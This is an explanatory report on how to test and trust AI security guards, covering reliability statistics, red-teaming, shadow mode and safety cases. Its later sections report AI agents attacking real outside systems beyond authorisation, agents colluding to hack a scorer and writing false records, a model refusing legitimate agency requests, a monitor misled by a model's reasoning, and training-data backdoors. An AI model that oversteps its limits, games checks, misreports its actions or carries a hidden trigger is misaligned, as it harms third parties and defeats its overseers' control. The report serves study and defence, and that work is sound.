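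Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles of driving would be enough to test for injuries. The owner of a guarded site could likewise measure frequent, less serious failures, such as being slow to notice staff at the fence. But these measurements help predict missed attackers only if both kinds of failure have the same causes.

### What engineers concluded in 1993

Software engineers had faced this problem long before. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

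Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program, and it runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is:

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about a 10% chance of running a full year without one. Any greater confidence has to come from something other than this record.

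Fixing each failure as it appears doesn't remove the limit, because the faults that cause failures most often show up first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military command system whose total testing time grew almost twelvefold while its estimated time between failures less than quadrupled. In some large systems, about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Random testing would almost never find such a fault in an AI guard.

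These papers don't show that very reliable software is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that were reportedly down for no more than three minutes a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers knew this from years of operating many switches, not from tests beforehand. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard strongly recommends statistical testing of software at its highest level, but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

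### Simulated and staged intrusions

Guarding is easier to test than flight control in one respect, because intruders are rare but the decision about each one is quick. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure would fall from 1.1 million years to 16 days. A fence alarm is closer to that kind of system. An AI that takes one second to judge a video clip could judge 30,000 clips in less than nine hours. It is harder to get 30,000 realistic and independent intrusions, with a correct answer for each.

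Simulation can supply the required number of test cases. It can also be used to compare two models, find weather in which both do badly, and test events too dangerous to stage, such as a fire during a break-in. But it can't establish how closely the simulated intruders resemble real ones. If 1% of real intruders do something that the simulator never generates, the guard might catch all 30,000 simulated intruders and still miss one real intruder in 100. Staging some of the simulated cases at the site would test the resemblance, but 300 staged cases without a failure would support a claim of only 99% reliability. Any claim above 99% would depend on trusting the simulator.

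Staged intrusions use real cameras, mud and people, so they give the best evidence about a particular site. But 300 crossings by the same ten people are not 300 independent trials. If the AI recognises one of them by a bright jacket, it will do so on all 30 of that person's crossings. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* makes the same point about an agent's repeated actions on one resource, and treats the number of trials given by the formula as a minimum.

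Testers also have to decide which conditions to stage. Suppose 1% of nights are foggy, but half of the staged crossings take place in fog because testers expect trouble there. The method by Li and colleagues can correct for this by giving each failure in fog a fiftieth of the usual weight. The correction only works if the testers know how common each condition will be on duty. They can estimate how often fog occurs from weather records, but they have no such data on whether the next intruder will climb the fence or dig under it.

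The safer approach is to require a system to pass the test separately in every condition. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that interact with networks, estimates that showing a damage rate below 1% takes a few hundred runs per condition. Testing five ways of crossing a fence in four kinds of weather, by day and by night, involves 40 conditions. At about 300 runs each, supporting a claim of 99% reliability would take about 12,000 crossings.

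### What a red team can show

In a red-team test, authorised attackers look for any way past the guard. A single success proves that a weakness exists, which makes red-teaming an efficient way to find problems. A failed attack is much harder to interpret, because it may be due to the attackers' lack of skill as much as the guard's ability.

Counting every attempt would also exaggerate the evidence, because a team that tries 300 versions of the same disguise has tested only one idea. It makes more sense to apply the rule of three to whole teams. If ten independent teams each spend a month on the site and none gets in, up to 26% of teams like them might still succeed. Showing that fewer than 1% would succeed takes about 300 teams.

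Testers can also ask whether they are still finding new kinds of failure. Li and colleagues estimate the chance that the next session will reveal one. They tried their method on records of coding agents, in which an AI judge had sorted the failures into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show with 95% confidence that the chance of finding a new kind was below 10%. A variant that relied partly on cheaper, less accurate labels required only 896 fully reliable labels, but 8,943 sessions.

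That is a lot of testing for a modest result. The result also only applies if the agent faces the same mix of tasks in use as in testing, which it won't if intruders look for its blind spots.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the AI runs beside the human guard, and the owner records its decisions without acting on them. This is a safe and inexpensive way to measure false alarms. With 10,000 visitors a day, the example gate would need 300 days without a false alarm to show the one-in-a-million rate calculated earlier. In practice it would take longer, because many of the visitors are the same staff every morning.

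Shadow mode, like the scanner trial in the New York subway, is much worse at measuring misses. About three armed people would come to the gate in those 300 days, and if the guard and the AI both missed one, the log would count both decisions as correct.

The human guard's actions can also hide the right answer. If an AI in shadow mode ignores someone at a fence, but the guard challenges the person, who leaves, the owner may never find out whether the AI was right. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses this problem for software that can stop a self-driving car. If the car brakes and nothing happens, that doesn't prove it needed to brake, so assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't.

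The log also has to record misses and false alarms separately. Salako and Muhammad found that less detailed records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to interpret them cautiously. In their invented example, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two false alarms and two misses. The overall error rate is less than 0.01%, but if only ten of the decisions involved a real threat, the system missed 20% of the threats.

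A trial in which a person approves the AI's actions gives limited evidence of how the AI would perform alone, which is what the owner needs to know. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that if the reviewer catches the bad decisions, a clean record is evidence about the reviewer. *READY or Not* (2026) separates the AI's performance from the reviewer's. It sets the confidence level above which a medical AI may act alone, freezes it, and then tests the AI on 375 new cases. The resulting statistical guarantee covers only the cases the AI handles by itself, and the paper assumes that human review works.

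### Evidence from before the test

Owners usually know something about the software already, such as that it has worked elsewhere or that its developer is careful. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to use such evidence without exaggerating it. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) explains that assessors state only the beliefs they can justify. They then use whichever set of more detailed beliefs consistent with these makes the software look least reliable.

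Suppose an owner wants to show that an AI misses fewer than one intruder in 1,000. Earlier evidence makes the owner 90% sure that it misses no more than one in 10,000, and the owner has no firm view about the other 10%. In the worst case, the good possibility is only just that good, at one in 10,000. The bad possibility lies just above one in 1,000, where it is hardest for tests to expose. After *n* clean trials, the owner's confidence in the claim is at least:

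0.9 × 0.9999^*n* ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999^*n* + 0.1 × 0.999^*n*)

This reaches 95% after about 830 clean trials, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three. But if the owner had been only 50% sure at the start, it would take about 3,270, so the method reduces testing only when the owner starts with good evidence.

The 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer who started with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Eight successes would give 90%. But each success must be a guard that misses no more than one intruder in 10,000, and showing that by testing alone would take 30,000 trials without a miss for each of the eight guards. The new guard would also have to be similar enough to the old ones for their record to count, and Littlewood and Strigini knew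 of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

The formula also assumes independent trials. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier findings that even small departures from independence can change the result considerably.

### Proving small parts

Unlike testing, mathematical proof can cover every possible input. An owner could prove that the program controlling a vault door never unlocks it without two valid badges, whatever the AI recommends.

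Engineers can prove reliability before deployment only for parts they have kept simple. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* argues that formal verification is practical only if designers plan for it from the start. Engineers cannot formally verify that a camera system recognises intruders, because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show an intruder.

Littlewood and Strigini stress that even a correct proof applies to a description of the system, not the system itself. The vault program may be flawless while someone has wedged the door open or cloned a badge. In 1993, they thought that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that they could not yet do so for any problem. Better proof tools may have changed that since, but they can't detect a wedged door or a cloned badge.

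### When evidence expires

A test result describes one AI at one site against one set of opponents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) says that a reliability claim needs measurements of the exact configuration in use. If the model, its instructions or its tools change, the operator should retest whatever the change could affect. Even small changes matter, as in the earlier example of Fable 5, where attacks succeeded three times as often after a minor update.

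The evidence can also become outdated even if the AI stays the same. A new floodlight, a growing hedge or a different cleaning schedule changes what appears on camera. Littlewood and Strigini warn that reliability measured in one environment can't be used to predict reliability in another. Attackers change too, probably in response to the guard. Li and colleagues note that if the chance of failure can change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, past trials provide no information about the next one.

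Retesting everything after each update would be expensive. Suppose a staged crossing costs $200 and takes half an hour, and testers work eight hours a night.

| Claim | Clean crossings | Cost per update | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | $60,000 | 19 nights |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | $600,000 | 6 months |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | $6 million | 5 years |

If the supplier updated the model every three months, retesting the 99.9% claim would cost $2.4 million a year, more than eight times what Caltrans paid for a year of robot patrols. Testing would also never catch up, because each round takes six months. The owner could run several tests at once or refuse most updates, but refusing updates would leave known weaknesses unfixed for longer.

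A supplier can cut the cost of testing a new model by running it on footage of old staged crossings, which takes minutes. *ANI-Gamut* describes a plan for a similar comparison, in which different systems face the same replayed faults and the cases where only one of them did damage are examined. For an AI guard, this would quickly show which intruders the new model misses that the old one caught. But if the supplier keeps adjusting the model until it passes, the recordings are no longer an independent test. They also can't show how an intruder would have reacted if the new model had spoken or switched on a light. A sensible compromise might be to replay all the old footage and stage 300 new crossings after each update.

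Statisticians are also working on ways to use evidence about one version of a system to assess the next, as the 2026 paper by Salako and Muhammad describes. One relies on arguing that the new version is at least as reliable as the old, which can be hard because a bad fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. Another, which Bishop and colleagues developed for self-driving cars, deploys a system gradually and uses each period of safe operation to justify the next step. A supplier could start with warehouses, where a miss is tolerable. Moving from there to a nuclear store would still require separate evidence, because the opponents would be different.

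### A safety case for a perimeter

A safety case combines all this evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Pan and colleagues advise engineers to write one, which they call a reliability case, before giving an AI more autonomy. It should state what the system is for, where it will work, what counts as a failure, and when the evidence needs renewing. Without those conditions, a figure such as 99% can mislead. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns against using statistical certificates for AI agents as unconditional safety claims, because the certificates depend on assumptions that audits don't test.

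In this hypothetical example, nobody may enter a fenced chemical store at night. The claim is that, for at least 99% of people who cross the fence, the AI will alert the response force within five seconds. Any later alert counts as a miss. The evidence below is invented.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Condition of use |
|---|---|---|
| The cameras cover the whole fence | Testers walked every metre of it, in daylight and in the dark | A guard watches any stretch where a camera has failed |
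| The AI recognises people who cross | 3,000 staged crossings without a miss, 300 in each of ten conditions | Same model, instructions, cameras and fence |
| False alarms don't overwhelm the response force | 60 false alarms in 90 nights of shadow mode | New shadow trials in each season |
| Reports get through | Proof that the alarm program always sends a report or a fault warning, and weekly tests of the equipment | Separate power supply and network link |
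| Real intruders are no harder to catch than the testers (weakest step) | Ten outside teams failed to get in | The supplier keeps the model private, and the owner reviews the case after a break-in at any site that uses it |

The 3,000 crossings would support a claim of 99.9% reliability if real intruders chose among the ten conditions in the same proportions as the testers. Nobody knows which conditions intruders will choose, so the case is limited to 99%, which the evidence supports for any mix of the ten.

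The last step is the weakest because more crossings of the same kind wouldn't strengthen it. Ten failed attacks leave open the possibility that 26% of similar teams would succeed. If one intruder in ten prepared as well as those teams, the highest miss rate consistent with the evidence would be about:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 26% = 3.5%

The case would then support 96.5%, not 99%. If every intruder prepared that well, it would support only 74%. The second and last steps also assume that the AI behaves on duty as it did in the tests.

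The owner could limit the claim to intruders who haven't studied the system, and the crossings do support that narrower claim. It might satisfy the insurer of an ordinary warehouse. At the chemical store, the intruders who matter most are those who have studied the system, so the owner would need another layer of defence that the same preparation wouldn't help them get past.

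## What would justify trusting the AI's own conduct?

The safety case for the chemical store assumed that the AI would behave on duty as it had in the tests. Employers make the same assumption about human guards and try to justify it by vetting them. Before people can work unescorted at an American nuclear plant, they must pass a psychological assessment and checks of their identity, past jobs, criminal record and finances. They then face random drug tests, and their colleagues must report odd behaviour. Many sites also have a two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with the most sensitive material.

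| Check on a person | Why it works | Nearest equivalent for an AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background check | Past conduct helps predict future conduct | Records of who trained the model, on what data, and how earlier versions behaved | A new version has no past of its own |
| Continuing fitness review | Trouble such as debt or drinking usually builds up and shows | Repeated tests, and a monitor that reads the AI's actions | Hidden behaviour may not show until someone triggers it |
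| Two-person rule | Two people seldom want to commit the same crime, and either can report the other | Approval by a person or a different model | Copies of one model may go along with each other |

An employer can put exact copies of a model in the same situation hundreds of times, change one detail and see what they do, which is impossible with a person. This helps with three separate worries, which are that the AI could misjudge its situation, that it could pursue something its operator did not want, and that somebody else could control it.

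### Misjudging the situation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model was asked to find a piece of secret information in a fictional company's network. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all run by security firms that scan new packages. One machine leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter the firm's database. In its written reasoning, the model mostly described all this as a simulation.

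Anthropic then showed each piece of evidence by itself to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the systems were real in about 1% of its steps. It could recognise the evidence, but it rarely did once it was following a plan. An AI guard could make the same mistake, because some guarded sites stage mock attacks. If it took the first alarm for an exercise, it might explain away every later sign that the intruders were real.

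Instructions also quickly became less effective. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in bounds, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the most recent text in its context, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. Orders given at the start of a 12-hour shift might therefore have little effect by the end. Repeating them before every decision would be easy, but it might not be enough, since the model carried on in 10% of reruns even when it had just been reminded.

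Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the test included that company, because it had the same name as the fictional one. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised an attack, so clearer orders might have prevented the incident.

An internal research model seemed to do better when it realised its target was real and stopped. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped only about one time in 18. An employer can't rerun a human guard's decision, so they would have seen only the one good decision and might have promoted him for it.

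Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the safeguards missing from these tests are running. It also found that the models stuck to their assigned tasks and did not try to hide their actions. Newer models behaved better in a simulated version of the test, where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

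Those rates are hard to interpret because the test deliberately provoked bad behaviour, and the newer models did harm only after correctly concluding that the situation was fake. Still, a guard that is careful only when it believes people are real would be a poor choice for an armed post, because it could harm real people if it mistakenly concluded they were fake.

### Pursuing something else

Misjudging whether the target was real does not fully explain what Mythos 5 did. At one decision point, when reruns included stronger signs that the target was real, the share in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when a message stated outright that the machine was live on the public internet.

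A larger incident at OpenAI gives clearer evidence that agents did things they knew their operator had not asked for. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines for METR how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another during a cybersecurity test, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

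Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed. The aim of their attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, and they often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues' findings weaken the case for a two-person rule that uses two copies of one model. Over 90% of the agents that were already active in the group quickly joined the attack. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, or saw no way to do it. Several agents risked failing the test themselves to help the others.

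Some agents showed restraint. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked the group before emailing the owner of a dataset, and dropped the idea when a third objected. A second copy of the same model may therefore block an action it finds wrong, but it offers little protection against an action both copies have come to accept. A person or a different company's model would be a better second approver. An AI guard should also have a simple way to report a colleague to a human.

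The agents also made false entries about their own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials, and the entries were mostly meant to deceive the scorer rather than people. They would still mislead an investigator who relied on them. A guarded site should therefore record the AI's actions on a separate system that the AI cannot alter.

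It's uncertain how much of this would carry over to a guard. OpenAI says the models were running with reduced safeguards and that an internal research model was mainly responsible, but about 5% of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public. Nobody would order a guard to hack another company, but a guard can easily receive an impossible order. An AI guard might have more alarms than it could properly check, like the lone operator in Bandlow and colleagues' model. If told to clear them all, it could satisfy its manager by closing the rest without looking.

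### Control by somebody else

A guard who behaves well may still be working for a burglar. The nearest equivalent in an AI is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present. A camera system could be made to ignore anyone with a certain sticker on their jacket. It could detect 30,000 staged crossings without a miss, and the testers would still not find the backdoor unless one of them happened to wear the sticker.

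Inspecting the training data can fail as a safeguard, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained another copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words. The trained copy never answered in German.

Next they trained a copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 harmless ones, written for other users without the German instruction. Adding the harmless lists created a backdoor: the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

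Clarke and colleagues suggest a simple explanation. Let *a* be how strongly the model links German with number lists, and *b* how strongly it links German with the name Michael. In the first set of lists the two always occur together, so the data only show that:

*a* + *b* = 1

Training then tends to put most of the weight on *a*, and an ordinary question from Michael gets an English answer. The clean lists have numbers without German, so *a* = 0 and therefore *b* = 1.

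The same thing happened with images, which are closer to a guard's work. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also included correctly labelled pictures of other digits. When those other digits had a patch, the classifier mistook them for a 7 9.8% of the time. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4 without patches to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%. The classifier almost never made this error on digits without a patch.

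These were small models, and the effect needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, which an attacker would have to get into the training data. Still, the result undermines the practice of vetting data by training a trial model on it. A supplier could buy a batch of footage, test it this way, find nothing wrong, and then mix it with harmless footage from its customers. The mixture could produce a backdoor that neither part would produce alone. Someone therefore has to test the finished model, and they will find the backdoor only if they try something close to the signal that triggers it.

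### How much control does the supplier keep?

The supplier trains the model and writes every update, so it has more influence over the model than any burglar does. This influence became the subject of a court case after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

A US appeals court upheld that decision 2–1 on September 25, 2026. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract. The judges said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though they did not doubt the company's good intentions. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting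 of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) quotes their concern that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly during a military operation.

A month earlier, a federal judge in California had reached the opposite result on a parallel decision under a different law, finding that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) also describes Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks it. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it first.

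The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The appeals judges said they did not dispute the California conclusions, but that the law before them did not require a bad motive. The California evidence is mostly about what a developer can do to a model after delivering it, whereas the appeals court was also worried about what the developer builds into it. A site owner can largely remove the developer's control after delivery by running its own copy and choosing when to install updates, but the risk from what was built in remains, whoever the supplier is. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which is reassuring about Anthropic but does not show that such models are safe.

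According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers. Her distinction is useful for guarding because an owner can test an open restriction and plan around it, or buy another product. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that a lawyer opposing the designation made a similar point at a hearing in May, saying the government can decline to buy a model that doesn't suit it.

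Open restrictions can still cause trouble. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this, but a guard that refuses a legitimate order during an attack fails when it is needed, and nobody can fix it in time. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the California judge gave too little weight to this kind of uncertainty. The uncertainty is a strong reason to settle and test every restriction before a guard goes on duty, but a weaker reason to want a guard with no restrictions.

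### Refusing an unlawful order

A guard who obeys every order is also dangerous. A factory manager might tell a guard to lock workers in or delete footage of an accident, and a president might tell soldiers to arrest the legislature. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, which gives soldiers and officials a chance to refuse. If AI systems loyal to one leader replaced them, that leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

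History gives this argument some support. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. But human refusal is not dependable. In Beijing two years earlier, a general refused to lead his troops against protesters, and the army deployed his troops without him.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend building AI that refuses unlawful orders too. It could do this better than people in some ways, because it has no career or family for a leader to threaten, and testers could check in advance how it responds to thousands of unlawful orders.

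Refusal by copies of one model would work differently from refusal by people, however. Take 100 human guards, each with a 10% chance of refusing an unlawful order, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is:

0.9^100 ≈ 0.00003

If 100 copies of one model replace a garrison's soldiers, and there is a 10% chance that the model refuses an order, there is a 90% chance that all 100 obey it. Soldiers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent either, but a leader still has to persuade many of them. The copies' decisions all depend on the same training. If that training makes the model refuse reliably, all 100 copies will refuse, which is more than anyone could expect of a human garrison, but they will all obey if someone secretly removes the model's tendency to refuse.

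Refusal also depends on the AI understanding its situation. Mythos 5 treated a real network as a simulation, and someone giving an unlawful order could claim it was part of an exercise. An AI might also refuse a lawful order because it looked suspicious.

Training an AI to refuse certain orders also conflicts with the appeals ruling, because it gives the developer the kind of influence that the majority treated as a security risk. The best solution is probably for lawmakers or the buyer to decide openly which orders the AI must refuse. Independent testers could then check that it refuses them, and no official or supplier should be able to change the list alone. Hard cases would remain, because lawyers often disagree about whether an order is lawful.

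### What the available checks can rule out

| Check | What it can rule out today | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural audit | Frequent misconduct in the situations tested | Misconduct in other situations, or a backdoor whose signal nobody tries |
| Interpretability, which examines a model's internal activity | Nothing reliably, though it can raise suspicion | Hidden aims or backdoors |
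| Provenance records | An unnoticed swap of the approved model for another | A flaw already present in the approved model |
| Outside evaluators | Some false or selective accounts by the supplier | Anything beyond their access, time or tools |

Behavioural audits are the most useful of these, but Anthropic's did not reveal that Mythos 5 could behave so badly. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that looked partly real and partly simulated and had no permitted solution. It has since added such exercises, and expects that other gaps remain.

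An audit also helps only if somebody acts on it. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for stopping when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but staff found it much more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now considers removing the exercises a mistake. Buyers may well choose a guard that doesn't stop to ask permission, because one that does is more annoying.

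Auditors should also be careful when reading an AI's explanations. Anthropic tested a monitor built on another Claude model and found that it would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the talk of a simulation in Mythos 5's reasoning convinced it that the actions were harmless. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and showed only the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the reasoning can also help a monitor catch harm. In the research model's case, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't noticed and described the harm. It would be safer to check both with and without the reasoning, and to investigate if either check raises a flag.

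Interpretability tools offered weaker evidence, which suggested that Mythos 5 was sometimes less sure that it was in a simulation than it claimed. But one of the main tools can produce false explanations, and the other gives only scores for single words. Such results could not justify putting an AI guard on duty, though they might justify taking one off duty for more tests.

Provenance records work well for a narrow purpose. A digital fingerprint of the model file can show that the deployed model is the one the testers approved. Records of the training data can help trace a fault afterwards, but the combined data can be unsafe even when each batch passes its checks, as the backdoor experiments showed.

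Outside evaluators can check a supplier's account, but only as far as their access allows. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. They could not run the main model involved. They also had far too many records to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have noticed any.

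The Decoder reported that METR has asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst ones. For someone choosing an AI guard, such a log would be the closest thing to a reference from a previous employer. The log could be incomplete, because a company can report only the incidents it finds. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. A second search, of about 481 million, found no others as serious.

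## How long have other machines taken to be trusted with lives?

AI guards have no track record, but people have already had to decide when self-driving cars, aircraft and automatic weapons can operate without someone watching them. The time between a convincing demonstration and service without close supervision has ranged from a few years to more than half a century.

| Machine | Convincing demonstration | Service without a person approving each decision | Wait |
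|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving taxi | 2014, a faultless drive around Palo Alto | 2020, in Phoenix | 6 years |
| Automatic landing of airliners | 1965, with paying passengers on board | None, since pilots still supervise | Over 60 years so far |
| Small pilotless air taxi | 2018, with passengers on board | 2025, when China permitted sightseeing flights that ground staff monitor | 7 years |
| Phalanx, a ship's gun against missiles | 1973, a prototype at sea | 1980, with a crew who can stop it | 7 years |
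| SGR-A1, a border sentry gun | 2006 | None publicly confirmed | 20 years so far |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Self-driving taxis took 34 years, counting from 1986, when a Carnegie Mellon University truck drove itself on roads.

### From one good drive to 14 cities

Karpathy told Patel that in about 2014 he had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in a car from the Google project that became Waymo. At the time, he thought the technology was very close. Ten years earlier, every vehicle in a US government race across the Mojave Desert had failed to finish, and the best had covered seven miles of a 150-mile course.

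Waymo (2020) dates its first driverless ride on public roads to October 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode through Austin in a car with a top speed of 25 mph. In summer 2019, a few hundred selected customers in Arizona began taking rides without a safety driver after signing nondisclosure agreements, according to TTNews' *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*. Waymo opened the service to everyone on October 8, 2020.

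Waymo expanded slowly at first, adding San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. By September 2026 it was serving 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone that month. AI guards could spread in the same way, with a long wait for the first site and much shorter waits for similar ones. The wait might not shorten as much between a warehouse and a nuclear store, which differ far more than Phoenix and Austin do.

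These cars still get some human help. Karpathy suspects that companies have moved the driver out of sight rather than removed the driver, though he told Patel that he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. The car requested help when unsure, as a good AI guard should, but the help made things worse.

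### What the crash record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The last column shows the difference in nines.

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Nines gained over people |
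|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 1.3 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 0.7 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 0.7 |

The 95% reduction is based on about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%, but even 85% would be a large improvement. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives some outside support. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a person would have reported, and they relied on mileage that Waymo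 provides voluntarily. Waymo's competitors don't provide theirs, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

Both comparisons use ordinary drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so they don't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, and neither side's data include much snow. Almost half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, so fewer people are in the car to be hurt. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports a deeper objection from Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon. Waymo often updates its software, and Koopman thinks the count of safe miles should restart after each major update. These objections could shrink the improvement, but they seem unlikely to account for a fivefold difference in injuries.

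Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to judge its safety on deaths alone. In January, Zipper reported two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, neither of them directly Waymo's fault. That is one per 64 million miles, compared with one death per 80 million miles for American drivers. But two crashes would fit a true rate anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million, so the comparison doesn't show which rate is lower. Waymo has now driven almost the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that calculation assumed no deaths over that distance. Koopman estimates that a clear answer will take about two billion miles.

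Waymo's cars have a good average safety record, but each of two recalls in 2026 involved a specific weakness shared by nearly the whole fleet. In spring, Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because they might slow down and then drive into floodwater on faster roads (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). In June, it recalled more than 3,800 after its cars entered highway construction zones at least 13 times (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026).

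Fixing a flaw can take longer than finding it. Waymo said it had finished updating its cars in November 2025 to stay stopped for school buses. A year later, US regulators opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the school bus violations had happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Children crossing a road don't look for software flaws to exploit, but a burglar who heard about a similar flaw in an AI guard would have had a year to use it.

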